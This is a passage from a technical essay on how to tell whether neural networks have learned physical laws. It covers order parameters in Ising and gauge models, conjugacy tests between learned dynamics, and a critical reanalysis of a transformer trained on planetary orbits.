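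In a second experiment, the expected order parameter was closely related to the square of the magnetisation along one axis, X. The network used this square, but also two products of nearby spins measured along another axis, Z. A network trained only on X measurements was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for one trained only on Z measurements. The two Z products alone could reproduce about 96% of the full network's decisions, although physicists do not normally treat either as an order parameter. Cybiński and colleagues also found many different internal representations with nearly the same accuracy, from which their method selects a simple one.

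### A disguised order parameter

In *Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter*, Morishita and Todo (2021) tested whether networks could find an order parameter that people would not recognise by eye. They chose a random sign τᵢ for each site of a 64 × 64 grid and multiplied the site's spin by that sign in every configuration. The energy becomes −Σ τᵢτⱼsᵢsⱼ and the order parameter becomes the average of τᵢsᵢ, but the phases and critical temperature stay the same. Even a perfectly ordered configuration looks random, with an ordinary magnetisation typically around 0.016.

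The networks had to assign each snapshot to one of nine temperatures. The disguise made little difference to their accuracy, which went from 21.3% to 21.5% for a fully connected network and from 95.7% to 94.2% for a convolutional one. The hidden units of the fully connected network followed the disguised magnetisation, and their weights had the same pattern of signs as τ. In over 75% of 1,000 runs, Morishita and Todo recovered all 4,096 signs from the weights, except that every sign could be reversed together. The training data contained no low-temperature snapshots from which the network could have copied the pattern.

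The convolutional network had learned the disguised energy. In over 90% of runs, the researchers could recover from its weights whether each pair of neighbours favoured equal or opposite spins. Anyone searching either network for the ordinary magnetisation would have missed what it had learned, even though the disguise is only a change of variables.

### Loops in gauge theories

In the Ising gauge theory, spins sit on the links between neighbouring sites of a grid. Each small square of the grid contributes minus the product of its four spins to the energy. Flipping all the spins on the links that meet at a site leaves the energy unchanged, because each square that touches the site contains exactly two of those links. Configurations that differ only by such flips represent the same physical state, a redundancy called gauge freedom.

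Take a square with corners 1, 2, 3 and 4, and suppose that its links are

u₁₂ = +1, u₂₃ = −1, u₃₄ = +1 and u₄₁ = +1.

The product of the four links is −1. Flipping the links at site 2 gives u₁₂ = −1 and u₂₃ = +1 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the product is still −1. Flipping the links at a site never changes the product around a closed loop, because a loop that arrives at the site must also leave it, and so passes through the flipped links in pairs. Physicists call such products Wilson loops. A single link is +1 in half of the equivalent descriptions and −1 in the other half, so the average of the links can't serve as an order parameter.

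In SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a simpler relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force, each link carries a 2 × 2 matrix U instead of a sign. A gauge transformation assigns a matrix Ω to every site and replaces the matrix U on the link from site x to site y with ΩₓUΩᵧ⁻¹. When the link matrices around a loop are multiplied in order, Ωᵧ⁻¹ from one link cancels Ωᵧ from the next. Only Ω and its inverse at the starting point remain, and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) cancels them.

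### What networks learned about gauge theories

Carrasquilla and Melko trained networks to distinguish random configurations from the lowest-energy states of the Ising gauge theory, in which the spins around every square multiply to +1. A fully connected network did no better than guessing, but a convolutional network classified all 10,000 test configurations correctly.

These lowest-energy states also have a large-scale structure of closed loops, known as topological order, but the network had learned the rule for small squares instead. To test this, the researchers flipped isolated spins in a regular pattern, which breaks the rule in some squares but preserves the topological order. The network classified most of these states as random. They then joined quarters of different lowest-energy states, which disrupts the large loops but leaves most squares intact, and the network classified the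 results as lowest-energy states.

Ponte and Melko could read the same rule from a kernel method. On a 5 × 5 grid, kernels that multiply up to three spins failed, but one that multiplies four succeeded. 600 of its many coefficients were large, which is the number expected if each of the 25 squares contributes one product, because four spins can be listed in 24 orders.

For SU(2), the transition separates a phase in which the quark-like charges are confined from one in which they are free. The order parameter is the Polyakov loop, the trace of the product of links along a line that wraps all the way round the time direction. Wetzel and Scherzer used a grid with two time steps and 8 × 8 × 8 points in space. They extracted the formula in four steps:

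1. They shrank the network's patches until it failed. Patches with both time steps at a single point in space were enough, while patches with only one time step were not.
2. They cut every configuration into 512 such patches and trained a new network on the patches.
3. They fitted the new network's output with a quadratic polynomial in the 32 numbers that describe a patch, which has 561 terms.
4. They kept the four largest terms and discarded the rest.

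Each link matrix is given by four numbers, a, b, c and d. With subscripts for the two time steps, the result was

7.38a₀a₁ − 7.23b₀b₁ − 7.30c₀c₁ − 7.46d₀d₁.

The Polyakov loop is 2(a₀a₁ − b₀b₁ − c₀c₁ − d₀d₁), so the network had learned a close approximation to it, up to a constant factor. Wetzel and Scherzer attribute the differences between the four coefficients to fitting errors. Gauge invariance supports this explanation, because any other non-constant quadratic expression in these numbers would change under some gauge transformation. But the small grid made the extraction easier. With eight time steps, the loop would be a product of eight matrices, which a quadratic polynomial could not express.

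### Gauge invariance as a test

A researcher can test a network for gauge invariance without recognising any formula, by applying random gauge transformations to a configuration and checking whether the network's output changes. If it does, the output depends partly on how someone chose to describe the system. If it never does, the output is a function of physical quantities alone, however strange the function looks. *Graph Neural Networks in the Wilson Loop Representation* (2026) explains that, for theories like the Ising gauge theory, loops around all the small squares, together with a few that wind around the whole grid, fully describe the physical state.

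The test is more reliable for outputs than for hidden units. Carrasquilla and Melko designed a simplified network by hand, with 16 filters that each respond to one of the 16 possible patterns of signs on a square. The signs multiply to +1 in eight of these patterns and to −1 in the other eight. Flipping the links at a site changes which filters respond but not how many respond in each group, so individual hidden units change while the output stays the same.

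Some newer networks are gauge-invariant by design. The graph network receives only loops as inputs, so a gauge transformation can't alter any of its internal quantities. *Wilson loops with neural networks* (Bellscheidt, Brambilla and colleagues, 2026) instead uses layers whose values change in a known way under gauge transformations, so that the final observable does not change. The trained network gave a much clearer signal than traditional Wilson loops. Networks like these would pass the test even with random weights, so passing it is no evidence that they have learned anything.

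Invariance also does not identify the quantity that a network uses. The energy of a gauge theory is invariant, and so is the rule for small squares that Carrasquilla and Melko's network learned. They needed altered configurations to show that it had learned this rule rather than the topological order.

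## How can two sets of learned dynamics be tested for sameness?

To test whether a network has learned a familiar law in unfamiliar variables, a researcher has to look for a change of variables that turns the known law into the rule by which the network advances its latent variables. Comparing the formulas or the shapes of the trajectories is not enough, because both depend on the choice of variables.

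### Conjugacy

Let f be the rule that advances one system by a step, and let g do the same for another. A conjugacy is an invertible map h from the states of the first system to those of the second for which

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

at every state x. Taking a step and then translating gives the same result as translating and then taking a step. The conjugacy is topological if h and its inverse are continuous, and smooth if both are also differentiable.

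The standard example uses two rules for numbers between 0 and 1. The tent map doubles x if x is below ½ and otherwise gives 2(1 − x), so its graph is two straight lines. The logistic map, g(y) = 4y(1 − y), has a parabola as its graph. Carney, González-Tokman and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Autoencoder Conjugacy Network to Learn Chaotic Maps*, give the map that relates them, which from tent to logistic is

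h(x) = sin²(πx/2).

From x = 0.2, the tent map gives 0.4, and h(0.4) = 0.345. Applying h first gives h(0.2) = 0.0955, and the logistic map then gives 4 × 0.0955 × 0.9045 = 0.345. The results agree exactly for every x, because both orders give sin²(πx). Later steps also match, with the tent map alternating between 0.4 and 0.8 and the logistic map between 0.345 and 0.905.

When time is continuous, the equation must hold for every length of time. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) contrasts conjugacy with a looser relation, topological equivalence, under which h must map trajectories to trajectories and preserve their direction but may change their timing. Two frictionless springs with periods of π and 2π are topologically equivalent, since the states of each move around nested ellipses, but they are not conjugate, because a conjugacy preserves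 periods.

### Canonical transformations

A canonical transformation also has to preserve the form of Hamilton's equations, whatever the Hamiltonian. Suppose that new variables Q and P replace a position q and momentum p. Let M be the matrix of derivatives of the new variables with respect to the old ones, and let J be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The test is

MᵀJM = J,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. For a single position and momentum, this says that the determinant of M is 1:

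(∂Q/∂q)(∂P/∂p) − (∂Q/∂p)(∂P/∂q) = 1.

The variables a = x + p and b = x − p from the first section fail the test because their determinant is −2. Doubling both x and p also fails, with a determinant of 4, even though it maps every trajectory of a spring to another trajectory of the same spring.

The first section also described the spring by a constant r and a steadily growing angle φ, where 2x = r cos φ and p = −r sin φ. That description is correct but not canonical. The energy is r²/2, so treating φ as a position and r as its momentum would give φ̇ = ∂H/∂r = r, while the angle really grows at a rate of 2. Replacing r with I = r²/4 fixes this. The old variables are then

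x = √I cos φ and p = −2√I sin φ.

The derivatives of x with respect to φ and I are −√I sin φ and cos φ/(2√I). Those of p are −2√I cos φ and −sin φ/√I. The determinant is sin² φ + cos² φ = 1, so the change is canonical. (The inverse change has a determinant of 1 too.) The Hamiltonian becomes H = 2I, and Hamilton's equations give

φ̇ = ∂H/∂I = 2 and İ = −∂H/∂φ = 0.

Physicists call I the action and φ the angle. This action is the area inside an orbit divided by 2π. It differs from the action of a path in Lagrange's formulation. For the spring released from rest at x = 1, the orbit is an ellipse with half-widths of 1 and 2, so its area is 2π and I = 1.

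### The allowed transformations decide the verdict

The laws ẋ = −x and ẏ = −2y each describe a quantity that decays towards zero. The map y = x|x|, which squares the size of x and keeps its sign, turns a trajectory x₀e^(−t) of the first law into x₀|x₀|e^(−2t), a trajectory of the second. The map and its inverse are both continuous, so the two laws are topologically conjugate.

No smooth conjugacy relates the decays e^(−t)x and e^(−2t)x. Any conjugacy h must send the resting point 0 to 0 and satisfy h(e^(−t)x) = e^(−2t)h(x). If h is smooth, differentiating both sides at x = 0 gives e^(−t)h′(0) = e^(−2t)h′(0), so h′(0) must be zero. The inverse of h then has no finite slope at 0, so it isn't smooth. The two decays therefore count as different under a test that requires smooth changes of variables, even though they count as the same under one that allows any continuous change.

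The looser standard leaves out a good deal of physics. *Theory IIIb* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018) states that linear systems in which every direction either grows or decays are topologically conjugate if and only if they have the same number of stable directions and the same number of unstable ones. A spring with weak friction and a spring with strong friction both have two stable directions, so they are topologically conjugate, although only the spring with weak friction oscillates as it comes to rest.

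The table shows which properties each kind of map must preserve. Topological entropy is the rate at which the number of distinguishable trajectories grows, and the table's results for it apply to a closed and bounded set of states.

| Property | Topological equivalence | Topological conjugacy | Smooth conjugacy | Canonical transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of equilibria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
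| Periods | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Topological entropy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eigenvalues at equilibria | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phase-space volume | No | No | No | Yes |

The tent and logistic maps both have an entropy of ln 2. At the fixed point 0, however, the tent map has a slope of 2 and the logistic map a slope of 4. For a one-step rule, this slope corresponds to an eigenvalue. The slopes can differ at 0 because h is flat there, so its inverse is not differentiable. At the other fixed point, 2/3 for the tent map and 3/4 for the logistic map, h and its inverse are smooth and both slopes are −2.

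A type of map can be ruled out quickly if it preserves a property on which the two systems differ. For example, if one system has three equilibria and the other has two, there is no need to search for h. Matching properties prove much less, since two different systems can agree on every property checked.

### Tests on two recordings

Often a researcher has only two recordings and no equations. *Testing topological conjugacy of time series* (Dłotko, Lipiński and Signerska-Rynkowska, 2023) proposes several tests for this case. One of them, ConjTest, needs a candidate for h. It takes a state in the first recording, along with its nearest neighbours, and maps them to the second recording in two ways. The first way advances the states by a few steps and then applies h. The second applies h, replaces each result with the closest state in the second recording, and advances from there. The score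 is the distance between the two resulting sets of states, averaged over the first recording and divided by the width of the second. A simpler test, KNN, does not need h. It pairs states that occur at the same time step in the two recordings and checks whether neighbours in one are also neighbours in the other.

Dłotko and colleagues recorded 2,000 steps of the logistic map from a starting point of 0.2 and compared them with three other recordings.

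| Second recording | ConjTest | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| Tent map from the matching starting point | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same logistic map from another starting point | 0.017 | 0.825 |
| Logistic map with 3.99 in place of 4 | 0.099 | 0.831 |

KNN did not distinguish a new starting point from a new law. The logistic map is chaotic, so two recordings with different starting points soon become unrelated when compared step by step. ConjTest did better because it compares states by their position.

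KNN also gave a score of only 0.003 for two rotations of a circle, one by twice the angle of the other. These rotations are not conjugate, but doubling every angle is a continuous map that carries one onto the other, although Dłotko and colleagues say that no such map exists. Doubling has no inverse because it sends opposite points of the circle to the same place, but it keeps neighbours together, which is what KNN measures. Running the test in both directions helps to detect maps like this.

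These methods produce scores rather than error probabilities, and Dłotko and colleagues say that they are not statistical tests. If h is a conjugacy and the second recording eventually comes close to every state, the ConjTest score tends to zero as that recording gets longer. A score that stays high is therefore evidence against the proposed h, but it does not rule out a different h.

### Networks that learn the change of variables

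Finding h is the hard part. In *Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings*, Bramburger, Brunton and Kutz (2021) jointly trained an encoder to act as h, a decoder as its inverse, and a simple formula for g between them. For the Rössler system, a chaotic system with three variables, they recorded one variable each time a trajectory crossed a chosen surface, then looked for a rule that gives each recorded value from the previous one.

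For one setting of the system, the network learned

g(y) = 3.9661y − 4.6718y².

Only the first coefficient describes the dynamics, because the second depends only on the unit chosen for y. With a suitable unit, the formula becomes the logistic map with 3.9661 in place of 4. A quadratic fitted directly to the recorded values corresponded to a logistic map with 3.6737. In an example forecast, the direct fit stayed accurate for about two crossings and the network for about seven. These results are good evidence of an approximate conjugacy, but they can't establish an exact one, because logistic maps with slightly different coefficients need not be conjugate.

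Bramburger and colleagues sometimes added a penalty that spread the latent values over the whole range from 0 to 1, to keep the encoder from shrinking all states into a tiny region. Huang and colleagues faced the same problem with video. Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023) also faced it in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, where they trained one network to imitate many others. A learned map from the original networks' states to the imitator's could have sent every state to zero, so they trained a map from the imitator's states to the originals' instead.

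Carney and colleagues fixed the middle of the network to be the logistic map, computed through the tent map, and trained only the encoder and decoder. One target was next x = 16x(1 − √x)², which becomes exactly the logistic map if y = √x. Its prediction error was 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. Two other targets were not conjugate to the logistic map. The error was 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the Pomeau-Manneville map and much larger, 9.1 × 10⁻⁵, for the doubling map. They conclude that errors tend to be higher where no conjugacy exists, but the Pomeau-Manneville error is too close to the first one for a low error to prove that a conjugacy exists.

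Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, compare two known or learned laws, ẋ = f(x) and ẏ = g(y), without simulating any trajectories. They train a smooth invertible network φ to satisfy

(∂φ/∂x) f(x) = c(x) g(φ(x)),

where c(x) is any positive function. The left side is the first system's velocity after translation. It has to point the same way as the second system's velocity, but the speeds may differ. Requiring c = 1 everywhere would make φ a smooth conjugacy. With the default setting, the method would count the decays at rates 1 and 2 as a perfect match through φ(x) = x, with no need for x|x|. Chen and colleagues say that users can make it sensitive to speed if they want to.

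### Comparing linear models

Another approach avoids the search for h by fitting a linear model to each system, based on the idea of the Koopman operator, and comparing the two models. In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) compared the models' eigenvalues for networks in training, treating the weights as the state. They first checked the method on two training algorithms known to be conjugate, measuring the total distance one set of eigenvalues must move to match the other. When they randomly shuffled the eigenvalues between the two algorithms, 25% of shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the real one, so the difference was not significant. For a third algorithm, conjugate to neither, no shuffle gave a distance as large as the real one. They then found that networks with 5 and 40 hidden units had clearly different training dynamics.

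Equal eigenvalues are a condition for smooth conjugacy near a stable resting point. Redman and colleagues present them as the condition for topological conjugacy, but the decays at rates 1 and 2 are topologically conjugate and have different eigenvalues.

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the whole matrices. It has three steps:

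1. Combine each measurement with several earlier ones, and keep only the directions in which these combined records vary most.
2. Fit a matrix that advances the result by one time step. Call the matrices for the two systems F and G.
3. Find the rotation or reflection Q that brings QFQ⁻¹ closest to G. The remaining difference is the distance between the systems.

Researchers still use it. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) applies it to the hidden states of networks trained on 12 tasks, and *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) proposes a faster, related method for estimating topological conjugacy.

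### Why a rotation may be the wrong change of variables

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that DSA searches through the wrong set of transformations. Its search over rotations misses some valid changes of variables and includes some rotations that do not correspond to any change of variables.

The spring shows the first problem. In the first section, the matrix that advances x and p by a time step of 0.1 had rows (0.980, 0.099) and (−0.397, 0.980). Changing only the unit of length, so that the variables are 2x and p, gives rows (0.980, 0.199) and (−0.199, 0.980). The squares of the entries add up to 2.09 in the first matrix and 2.00 in the second. A rotation can't change that sum, so even the best alignment leaves a distance of 0.22 between the matrices. A spring with a frequency of 3 instead of 2, described by 3x and p, has a matrix only 0.14 from the second one. Applied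 directly to these matrices, DSA's measure would therefore rate a different spring as more similar than the same spring in other units. Comparing eigenvalues would give the right answer in both cases.

For the second problem, Godara and colleagues use two systems of endless random sequences, one built from two symbols and the other from three. Each time step moves a sequence along by one place. The infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation turns one system's infinite Koopman operator exactly into the other's. But the systems are not conjugate, because a conjugacy would have to pair off the sequences that repeat every n places. The first n symbols determine such a sequence, so the first system has 2ⁿ of them and the second has 3ⁿ.

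The operators match because a general rotation can mix functions of the state in ways that no relabelling of states could. A relabelling that turns the function u into v must also turn u² into v², but a rotation can turn u into v without turning u² into v².

### A measure based on conjugacy

Godara and colleagues offer conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA) as a replacement. The researcher first chooses a family of candidate maps h. For each candidate, the method finds the matrix P that best expresses the second system's functions, evaluated at h(x), in terms of the first system's functions. It then computes

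‖PF − GP‖ / ‖P‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The final score is the smallest value over the family. If h is a conjugacy and the chosen functions capture the dynamics fully, PF equals GP and the score is zero. For the two descriptions of the spring, P would be the matrix that doubles x and leaves p alone.

In the first experiment, Godara and colleagues took ten logistic maps, with coefficients from 2 to 4, and made a distorted copy of each using h(x) = x + θ sin(πx). Each copy is conjugate to its original, so the pattern of distances between maps should not change. As θ rose to 0.30, the correlation between the old and new patterns fell below 0.5 for DSA but stayed close to 1 for CSA, which also approximately recovered θ.

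The next experiment kept the maps unchanged but used different functions to describe each side, waves on one and polynomials on the other. The correlation was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA. The last experiment used the delayed measurements that DSA normally works with. For pairs that were conjugate by construction, the CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08. The DSA distance rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 for strong distortions, even after division by the square root of the matrix size.

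CSA had a large advantage in these experiments because its family of candidate maps always contained the true one. The experiments confirm the criticism of DSA, but they don't show that CSA can find an unknown change of variables in a trained network. Godara and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the family of candidates. In their last experiment, for example, the two undistorted systems shrink the distance to a resting point by factors of 0.5 and 0.8 per step. A power map similar to x|x| makes them topologically conjugate, but the experiment's family of smooth maps does not include it.

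### Noise, finite data and imperfect maps

Noise can make two recordings of the same dynamics look as if they follow different laws. Dłotko and colleagues compared a rotation of a circle with a distorted but conjugate version of it, and ConjTest gave a score of 0.00. Random errors of up to 5% of a full turn raised the score to 0.142. A different rotation, whose angle differed by 2% of a turn, scored 0.201 without noise. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what two noisy recordings of the same system would give.

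No test of this kind can prove a conjugacy from finite data. An arbitrarily small change in a parameter can destroy a conjugacy, for instance by splitting an equilibrium in two, even though recordings from before and after the change are almost identical. For this reason, Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow (2025), in *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning*, use a coarser description of the dynamics, based on order theory and topology. They prove that the kind of approximation neural networks can provide is enough to identify this description.

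A map h that is too flexible causes the opposite error, a false match. Dłotko and colleagues compared a trajectory of the Lorenz system with records of only one of its three coordinates, z. These records can't capture the full state, because flipping the signs of x and y turns one solution into another with the same z. ConjTest still gave a perfect score of 0.0, because h matched each state with the record made at the same moment. When the records came from a second trajectory, the score for single values of z rose to 0.391. A researcher should likewise fit h on some trajectories and test it on others.

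Even a nearly correct h can fail a test that runs for too long. The tent map doubles small errors at each step, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 0.5 after nine steps. For chaotic systems, comparing short forecasts from many starting states is better than comparing one long forecast.

### The same motion with a different meaning

A conjugacy matches the motion of two systems, but it can't identify which variable is the measured position. Advancing the spring by a quarter of a cycle sends (x, p) to (p/2, −2x). This map is canonical and is a conjugacy from the spring to itself. Suppose a conjugacy h from the spring to a network's latent variables pairs the first latent variable with x. Applying the quarter-cycle map before h gives a second, equally exact conjugacy that pairs the same latent variable with p/2.

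To settle the matter, a researcher has to include the network's output in the test. If D is the decoder that turns latent variables into a predicted position, the extra condition is

D(h(x, p)) = x

for every state. Only one conjugacy can then remain for the spring, because the position over a short stretch of time also determines the momentum. Even then, the numbers could stand for something other than a position, because the charge in a circuit made of a coil and a capacitor obeys the same equation.

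## How can one unfamiliar law be told apart from many separate rules?

A network that predicts well may hold one law in an unfamiliar form, or many rules that each work only in some contexts. A researcher can show that it holds one law by finding a change of variables that turns a known law into the network's own. If the search fails, both possibilities remain. In a widely discussed experiment on planetary orbits, researchers concluded that a transformer had separate rules, and the details of the experiment show how much evidence such a conclusion needs.

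### Accurate orbits and five wrong formulas

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The dataset contained 20 billion tokens, the units in which a transformer receives data. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network learned to predict each body's next bin. Half the records used time steps of a week and half used steps of six months.

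The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Repeating a planet's last position would already score about 0.998, but the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller for predictions one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller for predictions 100 steps ahead.

The researchers then retrained the whole network to output gravitational force. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger test, they retrained it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They drew five random samples of 1,000 test points, which they called galaxies, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for the network's outputs in each. None of the five formulas matched Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the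 distance between them.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model".

### The inductive bias probe

They also designed the inductive bias probe, a test that does not depend on formulas. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when a few examples leave many possibilities open. They retrain a network on many small artificial datasets and examine how it generalises from each.

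The simplest version applies to systems with a finite number of states. Each dataset labels every state 0 or 1 at random, so inputs that lead to the same state have the same label. Vafa and colleagues then calculate two scores from the retrained networks' outputs on new inputs. One, for respecting state, is the share of pairs of inputs leading to the same state that receive the same output. The other, for distinguishing state, is the share of pairs leading to different states that receive different outputs.

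For example, suppose a counter starts on square 1 of a row. Inputs A ("right") and B ("right, stay") both move it to square 2. Inputs C ("right, right") and D ("right, right, stay") both move it to square 3. The table shows the outputs for A, B, C and D, in that order, after four retrainings.

| Labels of squares 2 and 3 | Network that uses the square | Network that uses the last move |
|---|---|---|
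| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The network that uses the square always gives A and B the same output, and likewise C and D, so it scores 1 for respecting state. Its outputs differ for 8 of the 16 different-state pairs, so it scores 0.5 for distinguishing state. No network can do better on average, because random labels coincide half the time. The network that uses the last move scores 0.5 for respecting state and 0.25 for distinguishing it. A network that always outputs 0 would score 1 and 0, so the probe needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect for each.

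Every network tested learned to predict legal moves without error on a row of five squares. Yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were higher for shorter rows.

### Othello positions with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on records of Othello, a board game in which players place tiles and flip their opponent's. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. When the researchers retrained networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves.

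They therefore split the score for distinguishing state by whether the different boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. The other four types of network showed the same gap, and Vafa and colleagues infer that the networks tend to group boards by their legal moves.

Another explanation is that boards with the same legal moves resemble each other in other ways too. In the row of squares, squares 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves, but they are also close together. They are 1.3 squares apart on average, compared with 2.3 for pairs that allow different moves. A network that treated nearby squares alike would show a similar gap without grouping squares by legal moves.

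It is also doubtful that better probe scores indicate more useful knowledge. Vafa and colleagues retrained the networks on three properties of the Othello board, such as which colour has more tiles, and report that networks with better probe scores learned these properties better. They give the sizes of the correlations but not their signs. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlations between combined score and accuracy are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with better combined scores did worse. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this, but the transformer's results alone also contradict the claim. Compared with an identical network that started from random weights, the transformer trained on Othello games scored lower for distinguishing boards (0.62 against 0.84) and about the same for respecting them. Yet it judged which colour had more tiles with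 96% accuracy, against 75% for the other network.

### When the choice of variables affects the score

Vafa and colleagues say that their probe is insensitive to equivalent representations because it depends only on whether two states are equal. This is true of their definitions for a finite number of states. If a network labelled squares 2 and 3 as 17 and −4, inputs that ended on the same square would still be in the same state, and the scores would be calculated the same way.

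The version for orbits instead describes a planet's state by six numbers: two for its position relative to the star, two for its relative velocity, and the two masses. Each of 100 datasets has 100 examples, and the target is a random weighted sum of the six numbers. The researchers compare the retrained network with an oracle, a simple model that receives the six numbers directly. They check whether pairs of inputs that get similar outputs from the oracle also get similar outputs from the network, and find a poor match.

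A weighted sum of positions and velocities is generally not a weighted sum of other state variables. For example, when the spring from the first section swings between 1 and −1, its position is x = cos φ, where φ is an angle that grows steadily. Suppose a network encodes φ and generalises in the simplest way, along a straight line. If it learns that the target is 1 at φ = 0 and −1 at φ = π, it will fit 1 − 2φ/π. At φ = 3π/2 this gives −2, but the true position is 0. The network could encode the spring's law perfectly and still fail, because the target is linear in x but not in φ.

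The same difficulty would arise for a network that described orbits by their size, shape and timing. Vafa and colleagues also tried a small nonlinear network as the oracle, with similar results, but its inputs were still the six Newtonian numbers. Their orbital probe therefore tests whether a network generalises as if it used variables close to Newton's. A low score could mean that the network has no single law, or has one in other variables.

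### A mass that the orbit does not reveal

A more basic problem with the force test is that the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which cannot be worked out from the network's inputs.

The planet's acceleration relative to the star is G(m₁ + m₂)/r², where G is the gravitational constant. Its path relative to the star therefore depends only on the sum of the masses. A planet of mass 0.001 around a star of mass 0.999 follows exactly the same path as a planet of mass 0.0000001 around a star of mass 0.9999999. The forces on the two planets differ by a factor of almost 10,000. The simulated planets covered this whole range of masses.

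The simulation treated the star's own movement as negligible, and according to Liu and colleagues the star sat at the origin, so its movement could not be used to infer the planet's mass. A heavier planet pulls its star further, but even if the star had moved, the shift would have revealed little about the mass at this resolution. Jupiter shifts the Sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), while each bin was 0.014 units wide.

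Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by including the true force at two moments of every test orbit in the retraining data. One force and one distance are enough to calculate m₁m₂, which determines the force everywhere else on the orbit. But to use these data, even a network that had learned Newton's law would have had to identify each orbit and store a separate constant for it.

### Different laws or noisy fits?

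The differences between the five formulas point to an unstable fit and do not show that the network used five laws. All five samples were drawn at random from the same retrained network and the same set of test points. If the network had one rule for light planets and another for heavy ones, each sample would contain a similar mixture of both, and a stable search should then return similar formulas.

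The formulas also seem to fit poorly. The second contains only the planet's mass, m₁, which was at most 0.001 in the simulation. With m₁ in those units, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) stays at 0.5403 to four decimal places, so the formula is effectively constant. The third and fifth can only vary between 0.54 and 1, while the true forces range over many powers of ten. Three of the five formulas contain m₁, which the network was not given.

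Symbolic regression can produce a strange formula even from fairly accurate forces. Internò and colleagues also ran it on the forces that their linear probe read from a frozen orbital transformer. One resulting formula was 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which gravity grows stronger with distance. Their best formula was 0.1/r² plus a sine term.

A correct formula also doesn't show that a single law produced the numbers. As a check, Vafa and colleagues applied the same procedure to an oracle that received the true state, including both masses, and symbolic regression found Newton's law in all five samples. But the oracle was a table of separate cases with no law in it. It looked up the two most similar states in its data and averaged their forces, and symbolic regression found Newton's law because those averages were accurate.

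### The case for the original conclusion

The oracle comparison shows that the search could find Newton's law when given accurate forces, so the network's forces must have been inaccurate or irregular. The comparison does not show that the task was equally feasible for a network that saw only positions.

Vafa and colleagues have stronger replies. In the test on our solar system, they divided the forces on each planet by the largest force on that planet, which cancels both masses. The network therefore needed only each planet's direction and relative distance, and it still failed. Internò and colleagues object that the retraining data contained only one star mass. Their objection applies to this test but not to the five formulas, for which the star masses ranged from 0.5 to 5. Liu and colleagues offer a further explanation for both failures. The network's internal map of the coordinates was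 rough, with an R² of about 0.86, which would make distances hard to calculate.

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses and recorded both positions relative to their centre of mass. The ratio of the two distances gives the ratio of the masses, and the orbital period gives their sum, so the inputs do determine both masses. The new network did no better, and symbolic regression returned m₁/eʳ. This is their best evidence against the missing-mass explanation, but it is not conclusive because such light bodies move slowly. Two bodies of average mass, 10 astronomical units apart, take about 300 years to complete an orbit, so 1,000 weekly observations cover only 6% of it.

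They also tested the large language models o3 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google). Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that they were forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. Yet all three can state Newton's law when asked, so failing this kind of test does not show that a model lacks the law.

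In the experiments, retraining the network on a new task did not make it generalise as Newton's mechanics would, so it would not serve a scientist who hoped to reuse it in that way. The experiments do not show whether the original network predicted orbits with one law or many.

### Do predictions agree where contexts overlap?

One way to test for a single law without relying on a familiar formula is to compare predictions of the same result made in two contexts. For example, the orbital transformer could predict a planet's position after six months in a single step or in 26 weekly steps. The two answers should agree if it uses one law for both, but may differ if it learned separate rules for weekly and half-yearly records.

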